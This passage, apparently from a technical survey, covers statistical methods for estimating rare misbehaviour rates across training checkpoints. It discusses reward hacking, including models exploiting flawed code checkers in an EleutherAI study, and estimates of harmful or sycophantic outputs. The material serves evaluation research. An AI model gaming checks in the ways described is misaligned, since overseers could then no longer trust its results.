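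$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=a+bt$$

This means the rate grows exponentially when it is low, and its growth slows as it nears 100%. The fitting program finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable.

In the best fit for the example, the odds of misbehavior increase by a factor of about 4.5 every 250 steps, so the rate doubles roughly every 115 steps. The band uses the usual normal approximation on the log-odds scale, which is rough with only seven cases.

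| Step | Fitted rate | 95% band from the fit | Separate 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.14% | 0.01% to 1.3% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 750 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 875 | 1.3% | 0.6% to 2.8% | none |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.2% to 6.0% | 1.1% to 6.4% |

Pooling hardly helps at step 1,000, because six of the seven cases come from that checkpoint. It helps most at the start of the run, where it cuts the upper limit by more than half. The judge flagged nothing at step 750, but the fit still gives a lower limit above zero there because of the shape of the curve.

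Much of that shape also depends on a single rollout, the only one the judge flagged at step 500. Without that flag, the fitted slope would have no finite value. The program would keep steepening the curve until it became a jump at step 1,000, and the estimate at step 875 would drop from 1.3% to zero.

A simple model of training suggests that the log-odds may not follow a straight line. In this model, the policy has two possible answers, a hack that earns 1 and an honest attempt that earns 0. An ordinary policy-gradient update moves the log-odds of the hack by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation and a large group, the amount is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Both amounts grow as a rare hack becomes more common, so the log-odds curve bends upwards and a logistic fit to early checkpoints predicts too little hacking later. Real policies have many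 possible answers and many prompts, but even in this simple model, feedback from the reward doesn't by itself produce a logistic curve.

The choice of horizontal axis is another assumption. The research group EleutherAI, looking for early signs of reward hacking, regressed its measurements on the logarithm of the checkpoint number. If the example uses the logarithm of the step instead of the step, the fitted rates become 0.8% at step 750, 1.5% at 875 and 2.5% at 1,000, and the model fits the counts about as well. But if training continued to step 1,500, the original model would predict a rate of 36% and the logarithmic one 12%.

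### Treating the checkpoints as draws from one distribution

A hierarchical beta-binomial model has no curve. It assumes that each checkpoint's true rate is a random draw from one Beta distribution, which it estimates from all the checkpoints together:

$$p_i\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad X_i\mid p_i\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p_i)$$

The estimated rate for a checkpoint with $X_i$ cases is $(\alpha+X_i)/(\alpha+\beta+n)$, which lies between the checkpoint's observed fraction and the common average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The less the checkpoints appear to differ, the larger $\alpha+\beta$ becomes and the closer the estimates are to the common average.

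The best-fitting values in the example are roughly $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=42$. With these values, the model estimates the rate at 2.6% for step 1,000, 0.5% for step 500 and 0.1% for the three checkpoints with no cases. This is a reasonable compromise between treating the five checkpoints separately and pooling them into one rate, but the model ignores their order. Its prediction for step 875 has an average of 0.7% and a 95% range from almost 0 to about 4%, the same as for step 125. Letting the average follow a logistic trend fixes this, and the Beta distribution then covers scatter around the trend, but five checkpoints are very few for estimating both.

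Evaluators have mostly used hierarchical models in which the order of the groups doesn't matter. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies the beta-binomial model to repeated tests of a fixed system, giving each prompt its own success rate. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) pools across tasks and illustrates how this steadies the estimate for a task with only about 100 questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools across prompts using a related model with normally distributed log-odds, and stops testing some prompts earlier than others.

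Two other works tested pooling more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted models with and without pooling across tasks. Its analysts chose a pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which compares how well models predict observations they were not fitted to. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts a system's success on a benchmark by combining a few observed outcomes with an average from public results. The average counts as much as two extra observations. The main test covered 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks. These results support partial pooling across tasks and systems, but neither work tested it on rare behaviour across the checkpoints of one run.

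### Letting the log-odds vary smoothly

A *Gaussian process* uses the order of the checkpoints without fixing a formula for the curve. It treats the log-odds $g(t)$ as a random function whose values at any set of steps follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* specifies how strongly two steps are related, for example

$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(g(s),g(t)\bigr)=v\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

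where $v$ sets how much the log-odds vary overall and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly they can change. The output is a curve with a band that usually widens between checkpoints.

The choice of $\ell$ is the model's main assumption. If $\ell$ is 500 steps, checkpoints 250 steps apart have a correlation of 0.88 and share most of their information. If it is 100 steps, the correlation is 0.04, and the model estimates each checkpoint almost entirely from its own count. Five checkpoints are too few to estimate $\ell$, so it has to be estimated from similar runs with closely spaced checkpoints.

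Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, use a close relative of this model, also to choose training prompts. They let the log-odds of success on each prompt follow a random walk:

$$g_t=g_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad w_t\sim\mathcal N(0,Q_t)$$

They set $Q_t$ in proportion to the size of the latest change in the model's weights. The uncertainty about a prompt therefore grows at every step where the prompt isn't tested, and it grows faster when the weights change more. A similar rule could work for saved checkpoints, since a developer can compute the distance between two sets of weights without running any rollouts.

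Zhu and colleagues' predictions differed from the success rates observed immediately afterwards by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.40 for the discounted method of Qu and colleagues. Part of that gap may arise because the older method predicts with a random draw from its distribution instead of the mean. An error of 0.15 is still good, because the observed rates came from only eight rollouts per prompt. If the true rate is one half, even a perfect prediction differs from the observed fraction by 0.14 on average. But 15 percentage points is five times the highest rate in the example, so the test doesn't show how well the method tracks rare behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' filter also treats the observed log-odds as normally distributed, which doesn't work when there are zero cases, because the log-odds are then minus infinity. For rare behaviour, the evaluator should use the binomial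 probabilities of the counts directly.

A random walk also leaves more uncertainty about the gap in the example. Suppose the evaluator knew the true rates at steps 750 and 1,000 to be 0.6% and 2.7%, and suppose the log-odds typically move by 1.5 in 250 steps, as in the logistic fit. Halfway between two known points, a random walk has a quarter of the variance of the whole move, so the log-odds at step 875 have a standard deviation of 0.75. The 95% range is then 0.3% to 5.4%, which is wider than the logistic band even though it assumes perfect measurements at both ends.

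Other published work uses Gaussian processes to relate prompts instead of training steps. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) updates a Gaussian process at each training step, with a kernel that gives similar prompts similar estimated success rates. *ProEval* (2026) uses one across test inputs to find failures with few evaluations. EleutherAI tried Gaussian processes for predicting which exploits a model would learn, but the method added many adjustable settings without improving the predictions.

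### Allowing a sudden change

The most serious objection to smoothing is that a policy may learn to use a hack within a few dozen steps. A smooth curve then spreads the change over hundreds of steps, so the estimated rates are too high before the change and too low after it.

A *change-point model* assumes that the rate changes abruptly, with one value up to some step $\tau$ and another afterwards. The evaluator estimates both values and $\tau$. *Fast likelihood-based change point detection* (2023) compares the probability of the data under one constant rate with their probability under two rates, choosing the $\tau$ that maximizes the second. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) instead applies Fisher's exact test at every possible split and places the change where the evidence is strongest, which doesn't require knowing the rate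 before the change. A model can also include several changes, and *An Encoding Approach for Stable Change Point Detection* (2021) proposes an algorithm for finding them.

In the example, the best-fitting single change lies between steps 750 and 1,000, with a rate of 0.125% (1 in 800) before it and 3% after it. The counts are at least 30 times as probable under this change as under a change in any other gap. The fit can't locate the change more precisely within the gap, because a jump at step 751 and one at step 999 lead to the same predictions for all five counts.

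Only data from inside the gap can locate the jump. If the developer has saved more checkpoints than the evaluator tested, the evaluator can test one near the middle, decide which side of the change it is on, and repeat in the remaining half. Four tests narrow 250 steps to about 16. With 200 rollouts per test, the evaluator could classify a checkpoint as after the change if the judge flags at least two rollouts. At the estimated rates, each decision would be wrong less than 3% of the time. The search takes 800 rollouts and assumes a single jump of about the estimated size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows the value of saving checkpoints often. In that study of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 5 steps in a 40-step run and found that the last one before misalignment typically came between steps 8 and 24.

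Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a language-model agent that searches training logs in a similar way. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about the hack, and bisects the region where the hack appears. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in the scoring to compute a reference onset for each run. Over six runs, the better version of the agent missed that onset by 20 steps on average. It could get this close because the logs held outputs from throughout training.

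A change-point model can mislead when a behaviour spreads gradually. Wang and colleagues calculated each onset with 12 different pairs of thresholds. The estimated onset of a bias towards certain words on a healthcare dataset ranged only from step 91 to step 95, but that of a formatting bias on an instruction-following dataset ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the behaviour spread gradually. A change-point model fitted to the second run would still return a single step, though no sudden change took place.

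### What five points can decide

The methods give very different estimates from the same 1,000 rollouts:

| Method | Step 750 | Step 875 (not tested) | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts, joined by a straight line | 0% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Moving average over three checkpoints | 1.2% | no estimate | 1.5% |
| Isotonic fit | 0.25% | 0.25% to 3% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
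| Beta-binomial | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| One sudden change | 0.125% | 0.125% or 3% | 3% |

If the rate may jump but stays between its values at the two neighbouring checkpoints, the observed fractions allow any rate from 0 to 3% at step 875. This range ignores sampling error, and using the upper end of the separate interval for step 1,000 extends it to 6.4%.

The data rule out some possibilities. The counts are about 700 times as probable under the fitted logistic curve as under the best constant rate, and about ten times as probable as under a straight-line rise from zero at step 0. But they are 1.7 times as probable under a model with a sudden change as under the logistic curve. This is hardly any evidence for a sudden change, particularly because that model has an extra parameter. Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, would require a factor of at least 2.7 to justify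 the extra parameter.

Leave-one-out checks are no more decisive. A logistic fit to the first four checkpoints predicts a rate of 0.3% at step 1,000, a tenth of what the evaluator observed. The prediction's 95% band runs from almost zero to about 18%, so the check doesn't refute the logistic model either.

The choice matters most for the fitted band. A band of 0.6% to 2.8% at step 875 shows how much the curve could vary, assuming the rate follows a logistic curve. If the rate instead jumped from 0.125% to 3% somewhere in the gap between checkpoints, the true rate at step 875 is one of those two values, and both lie outside the band. On the log-odds scale, the band is even slightly narrower at step 875 than at step 1,000, where the evaluator ran 200 rollouts. More rollouts at the same five checkpoints would narrow the band further but wouldn't test whether the rate follows the curve inside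 the gap.

The band also does not apply to other runs, because all 1,000 rollouts come from one run. To get a band for the training recipe, an evaluator has to fit several runs and include the variation between them in the model.

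## Sampling where failures are likely and reweighting

The estimates in the example still rest on seven flagged rollouts, because fitting a trend doesn't produce any new cases. With *importance sampling*, the evaluator gets more cases by sampling from a proposal distribution, such as a copy of the policy altered to cheat, and weights each case to correct for the alteration.

### The estimator and its error

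Take one fixed prompt. If $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of producing output $y$ and $J(y)$ is the judge's 0-or-1 verdict, the elicitation probability is a sum over all possible outputs:

$$p=\sum_y \pi(y)\,J(y)$$

Now let $q(y)$ be the probability of the same output under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ turns the sum into an average over outputs from the proposal:

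$$p=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,J(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[w(y)\,J(y)\bigr],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

The evaluator can therefore draw $n$ outputs from the proposal and compute

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i)\,J(y_i)$$

If the policy is a thousand times less likely than the proposal to give a certain cheating answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every bad output the policy can. The same correction works for prompts. An evaluator who draws difficult prompts from a distribution $r$ instead of $D$ multiplies each case by $D(x)/r(x)$.

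Weighting outputs requires more access than counting them. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so $w$ is a product of ratios, one for each token, and computing it requires the probability of every token under both models. A developer can get these probabilities, but an outside tester who sees only the model's answers can't. If the policy is an agent with tools, the probabilities of the tool outputs cancel out of the ratio because they are the same whichever model made the call.

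Since $J^2=J$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1n\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[w^2J\bigr]-p^2\Bigr)$$

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this into two parts. Let $r$ now be the proposal's failure rate, and let $c^2$ be the variance of the weights among the failures divided by the square of their mean. Then

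$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{c^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary error of counting events that happen at rate $r$, so it shrinks as the proposal produces failures more often. The second term is zero if all failures have the same weight. A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the policy. Its estimate would have no error, but constructing it would require knowing $p$ in advance.

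Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 10% of rollouts sampled from the proposal are failures, and every failure has weight 0.001. With 1,000 samples, the judge flags about 100. The relative variance is $(0.9/0.1)/1{,}000=0.009$, and its square root gives a relative error of about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million rollouts for the same accuracy, and with only 1,000 it would have a 90% chance of finding no failures.

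Real weights are uneven. The usual summary of how uneven they are is again an effective sample size, though not the one for repeated prompts:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_iJ_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i (w_iJ_i)^2}$$

When the failures have equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of failures. If one of the 100 failures had weight 0.1 instead of 0.001, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would fall to about 4, because that one output would supply half of the estimate. The estimated relative error, $\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}}-1/n}$, would rise from 9.5% to about 50%.

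### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Now suppose that the policy has two ways of failing, each with a probability of 0.5 in 10,000. The proposal fails in the first way 10% of the time, so these failures have weight 0.0005. It fails in the second way only once in a million samples, so those failures have weight 50. The estimate is still right on average:

$$0.1\times0.0005+0.000001\times50=0.0001$$

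But there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 samples in a test will fail in the second way. The evaluator then sees about 100 failures of equal weight and estimates the rate at 0.5 in 10,000, half the true value. The effective sample size is 100 and the error bar is 9.5% of the estimate, the same as in the example where the estimate was correct. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 in 10,000 and excludes the true rate. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a single output with weight 50 raises the estimate to 5%, 500 times the true rate.

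This is *under-coverage*. The true relative error in the example is about 1,600%, and reducing it to 9.5% would take 28 million samples, 25 times as many as direct sampling. None of this is visible in the data, because the error bar and the effective sample size are both computed from the outputs that the proposal happened to produce. Yang and colleagues note that unseen failures can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high. Another common check is that the weights of all samples, flagged or not, should average 1, but the missing failures change that average by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice.

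Under-coverage usually makes an estimate too low, which is dangerous when the goal is to show that a behaviour is rare. One twentieth of the estimate is a valid 95% lower bound on the true rate, however bad the proposal. This is because the estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it can reach 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. No comparable rule gives an upper bound without an assumption about coverage.

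Drawing some of the samples from the policy itself partly fixes this. If a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts comes from the policy and the evaluator treats the whole mixture as the proposal, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$, and the variance is at most $1/\alpha$ times that of direct sampling. With an even split, the weight of 50 in the example falls to at most 2. But mixing doesn't reliably find failures that the proposal misses. 500 direct rollouts have only a 2.5% chance of showing the second way of failing, so the typical estimate would still be half the true rate.

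### Learning where an agent fails from weaker agents

A good proposal is hard to find because failures are too rare to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found one for reinforcement learning agents by using the training history. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often than the final one, and perhaps in similar situations. The researchers trained a neural network on records from training to predict the probability $f(x)$ that an agent fails from starting condition $x$, with the stage of training as an additional input. They then used the predictions to choose starting conditions for testing the final agent.

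The evaluator in this setting controls only the starting condition, and what follows is partly chance. The part of the variance that depends on the proposal is

$$\sum_x \frac{D(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. A condition that fails 100 times as often should therefore get 10 times as many tests. To sample from this distribution, Uesato and colleagues draw an ordinary starting condition and accept it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, repeating until one passes. Drawing and screening conditions costs little compared with running the agent. The predictor doesn't need to be right about the overall failure rate, because doubling every $f(x)$ leaves the proposal unchanged.

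They tested the method in two simulators. In one, an agent drove a car on randomly generated tracks, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing, and a failure was a fall. The table shows how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| Simulator | Direct sampling | With the failure predictor | Saving |
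|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings were much larger for finding a single failure, at 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid in the median case. Finding one failure is easier because the tester can concentrate on the worst conditions, whereas estimating a rate requires samples from all conditions. To check the estimates, Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million direct episodes in the driving simulator and 20 million in the humanoid one.

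They also compared 50 humanoid agents saved at even intervals during training, leaving out the beginning, when failures were common. Direct sampling had found no failures in 36 of the 50 by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor-guided tests soon found failures in the weaker agents, and the agent selected using these tests was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by direct sampling.

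The method depends on the earlier agents' failures resembling the final agent's. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure under some conditions. They suggest also running direct sampling and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of sampling.

Reward hacking often becomes more common during training, so later checkpoints tend to produce more examples of it than earlier ones. In the five-checkpoint example, an evaluator could use the step-1,000 policy, which misbehaves about 3% of the time, as the proposal for step 750. The evaluator could then reuse the same rollouts for every earlier checkpoint by recomputing the weights. However, the rollouts would show only the hacks that the policy still used at step 1,000. If it had used a clumsier hack at step 500 and then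 dropped it, the estimate for step 500 would be too low.

### Proposals for language models

Yang and colleagues summarise *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), which applied importance sampling to a simpler case. The input is random text, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the goal is to estimate how often that token is a particular rare one. All the randomness is in the input, so the proposal is a distribution over inputs. Wu and Hilton built it by using gradients to find input tokens that raise the target token's score, or by a random search that favours high-scoring inputs. They also tried fitting the tail of a score distribution, which needs no proposal.

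Most misbehaviour involves whole answers sampled token by token, which makes the weights harder to control because small differences between the two models accumulate with length. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the total is roughly normal. The uneven weights then multiply the number of failures the evaluator needs by $e^{1}\approx2.7$ for a 100-token answer and by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ for a 1,000-token answer.

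Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, limit this by changing only the beginning of an answer. They sample it using a steered copy of the model, made by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. The vector is the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless examples. They blend the steered copy's token probabilities with the original model's. After a set number of tokens, they switch to the original model alone, so every later ratio is 1. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing many combinations on a tenth of the prompts.

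Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 requests for harmful help, and two of those models on questions that invite flattery or made-up facts. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But when the rate is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples contain only one case on average, so the reference values are very uncertain at the rates where the method would be most useful. In the comparison on harmful requests, they also left out every prompt for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, which was about 82% of the prompts for one model, Olmo-3-7B. The test therefore mostly covers rates that direct sampling can already detect.

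Yang and colleagues train their proposal instead of steering it. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, samples outputs from a copy of the model and adjusts the copy to increase a score that correlates with the failure. A penalty discourages the copy from moving too far from the original. Training strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and relaxes it otherwise. The score should cover all the harmful outputs, even if it also covers harmless ones. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the probability of a delete command is a suitable score, even though many delete commands are harmless. A score that left out one route to the failure would cause under-coverage that the penalty couldn't fix.

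They tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most of the events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. For these events, the model's own token probabilities give an accurate reference rate even at 1 in a billion. This makes the test more rigorous than a comparison with direct sampling, though it is much further from real misbehaviour.

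For events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of repeats. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the computation for training the proposal, the method used about 950 times less computation. For more common events, training the proposal took more computation than it saved. When the event was three common words appearing in a given order, at a rate of 0.26%, the method needed 12 times fewer samples but about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling. In that group of events, the method began to save computation at a rate somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30,000. At rates like those in the five-checkpoint example, direct sampling would take less computation.

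The choice of error measure affects how such methods compare. Yang and colleagues measure error in orders of magnitude because squared relative error hardly penalises low estimates. Under squared relative error, an estimate of zero has an error of 1 and an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, so a method that consistently missed half the failures could look better than one that occasionally overshot.

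*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples every token from the original model rather than from a separate proposal distribution. The program pauses at set points and decides which partial answers to continue. Suppose it has 100 partial answers, each with weight 0.01, and two of them look more likely to end badly. It can replace those two with 50 copies in total, each with weight 0.0004, and keep 50 of the other 98, each with weight 0.0196. The final estimate is the summed weight of the flagged answers, and it is unbiased because each group's total weight stays the same. A poor guess about which partial answers are likely to end badly only makes the estimate noisier.

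The savings are modest. When a small model wrote children's stories and the aim was to estimate how often they were toxic, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. The version that grouped partial stories by their toxicity score alone needed two to three times as many. The more successful versions grouped them first by the model's internal activations and only later by the score, because the first few words rarely show whether a story will become toxic. Liu and colleagues also report that these versions came closer to the reference rate than the steering method of Angell and colleagues. But the reference rate was based on 13 toxic stories in about a million, so its relative error is about 28%, which is too large to show which method is more accurate when their estimates differ by a few per cent.

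In a more convincing experiment, they changed the definition of the event after sampling. They set up each method to estimate how often a story exceeded a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples with a lower threshold. The steering method and another proposal-based method were within 8% of the reference for the original event, but fell about 60% short of the reference for the wider event. That second reference was based on about 300 cases, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The proposals rarely produced the milder toxic stories that now counted. All four weighted-ensemble versions stayed within 15% of the reference. An evaluator who built a proposal for one kind of cheating would therefore need to check its coverage again before reusing it for a broader definition.

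These methods for sampling whole answers deal with one prompt at a time, and even similar prompts can have very different failure rates. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for the original wording would be almost no help in estimating the rate across all 26 wordings.

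### A test across checkpoints

All the language-model tests described above used finished models. EleutherAI instead applied importance sampling to successive checkpoints of one training run, to see whether the method could measure cheating before direct sampling found much of it.

EleutherAI used a set of programming problems, each with a deliberately flawed program for checking answers. One checker, for example, skips all its tests if the submitted code contains a certain phrase. Every prompt included a hint that revealed the flaw. EleutherAI counted an answer as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a sound one. It trained the model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some exploit types and tested it on others.

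EleutherAI assumed that a reasoning model is most likely to cheat by first thinking about cheating, and constructed the proposal accordingly:

1. It trained a second copy of the model, the *donor*, on questions followed directly by cheating answers, with no reasoning in between.
2. It let the donor solve problems with reasoning. The donor still cheated about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually showed the intention.
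3. It took the opening words of that reasoning, put them at the start of the tested checkpoint's own reasoning, and let the checkpoint finish the answer.
4. It weighted each resulting exploit by the ratio of the opening's probability under the checkpoint to its probability under the donor.

The checkpoint writes everything after the opening, so the weight covers only the opening. At the first checkpoint, the tested model also gave the donor's five-word openings a higher log-probability (−15.8) than openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−28.8) or by a donor from a different model family (−44.5). The original donor's openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

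For comparison, EleutherAI measured the exploit rate directly, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints and 3 at the others.

| Checkpoint | Measured rate | Importance-sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% | 35 times too low |
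| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 5 times too low |
| 76 | 35% | 140% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 44% | 110% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 61% | 110% | 1.8 times too high |

The last column is calculated from the two rates. The ratios EleutherAI reports for checkpoints 6 and 25 are a tenth of those calculated from its published rates.

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. They became roughly right only once cheating was common enough to count directly. Some estimates exceeded 100%, which is possible because the formula doesn't cap the weighted average at 1. The first measured rate is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 in 10,000, so sampling noise can't explain a 100,000-fold gap.

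EleutherAI looked for the cause by searching the reasoning behind the directly observed exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no such word. At checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 had none, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. The early exploits looked accidental, the result of ordinary reasoning that happened to end in cheating code. The donor's openings began with the intention to cheat, so they almost never produced this kind of exploit, and the resulting under-coverage left out nearly all of the failure probability.

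The evidence for this explanation is thin at the start, with only four exploits to examine at checkpoint 6. Four types of exploit were more complicated, and direct sampling found none of them before checkpoint 25. When they did appear, the estimate was close to the measured rate (0.08% against 0.10%), which also fits the explanation. A complicated exploit is presumably harder to commit by accident, so the donor's openings would cover more of the ways it happens. At checkpoint 44, however, the estimate for these types was five times too low.

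The estimates worked better as a warning. EleutherAI tested whether the slope of the estimates over the first two or three checkpoints could predict which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%. The score was the probability that a type that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The slope scored 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. With three checkpoints, estimates made with openings from the unrelated donor scored 0.82, and those made with Claude's openings scored 0.52. Tracking the probability of example exploits instead scored 0.45.

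Inaccurate estimates like these would still have the right slope if their bias were constant. If the proposal always covered a tenth of the failures, for example, the logarithm of the estimate would rise at the true speed. But the bias varied widely. Between checkpoints 1 and 100, the measured rate rose about 1,500-fold, while the estimate rose almost 400-million-fold. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the measured rate rose by half, while the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000. A developer therefore can't use the slope to measure how fast cheating is growing. EleutherAI suggests that the slope tracks deliberate cheating, which became the main kind only later.

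The prediction task was also easy. Exploits emerged in six of the 16 combinations of model and exploit type, and eight of the ten where they didn't came from a control model trained on unrelated data. The task was therefore mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. In the model trained on exploits, only two exploit types failed to emerge. The slopes correctly ranked both below the other six, but random slopes would do so about once in 28 tries, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

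EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, because it was cheaper and gave a more predictable learning curve. In a reinforcement learning run, the curve may be much less regular, and a developer needs to know which of the possible exploits will emerge under the same training. The donor also needs examples of the exploit to learn from, so it could warn of an unanticipated hack only if that hack resembled a known one.

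## Extrapolating from graded scores before any failure is seen

Importance sampling needs a proposal that fails in the same ways as the policy, and an evaluator who has seen no failures can't check whether a proposal does. The evaluator can instead measure how close the policy comes to failing on each prompt, then extrapolate from the closest cases.

### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Suppose an evaluator tests two checkpoints on 200 prompts each. At the first, every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. At the second, 190 prompts have that same probability, but the other ten average 0.5%. With one rollout per prompt, the judge would almost certainly flag nothing at the first checkpoint, and would flag nothing at the second about 95% of the time. But someone who knew each prompt's elicitation probability would immediately see that the average is about 250 times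 higher at the second checkpoint.

If the failure is a fixed piece of text, the evaluator can compute its probability directly. The evaluator runs the model once on the prompt followed by the text, then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the text. A single pass is enough, however small the probability. Jones and colleagues did this with sentences that give away a step in making a dangerous substance. The drawback is that the calculation leaves out responses that give the same information in other words.

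Otherwise the evaluator has to sample many answers to each prompt and count the failures. This catches failures in any wording the judge recognises, but rare failures again take many samples to find.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small evaluation. They assume that both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. With $m$ evaluation prompts, their *Gumbel-tail method* has four steps (all logarithms are natural):

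1. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$ and convert it to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all prompts that score at least as high as the $i$-th of them as $i/m$.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares by least squares. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the line is $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
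4. Extend the line to $Q_\psi(n)$, the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

For the last step, setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives

$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

and the forecast probability is $Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$. Jones and colleagues print the formula for $Q_\psi(n)$ with $-b$ instead of $+b$. That doesn't follow from their own fitted line, so it is presumably a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the version above.

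Suppose that the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. Then $-\log p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter less. A straight line in $\psi$ means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same fraction with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Share of prompts above this level | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability |
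|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
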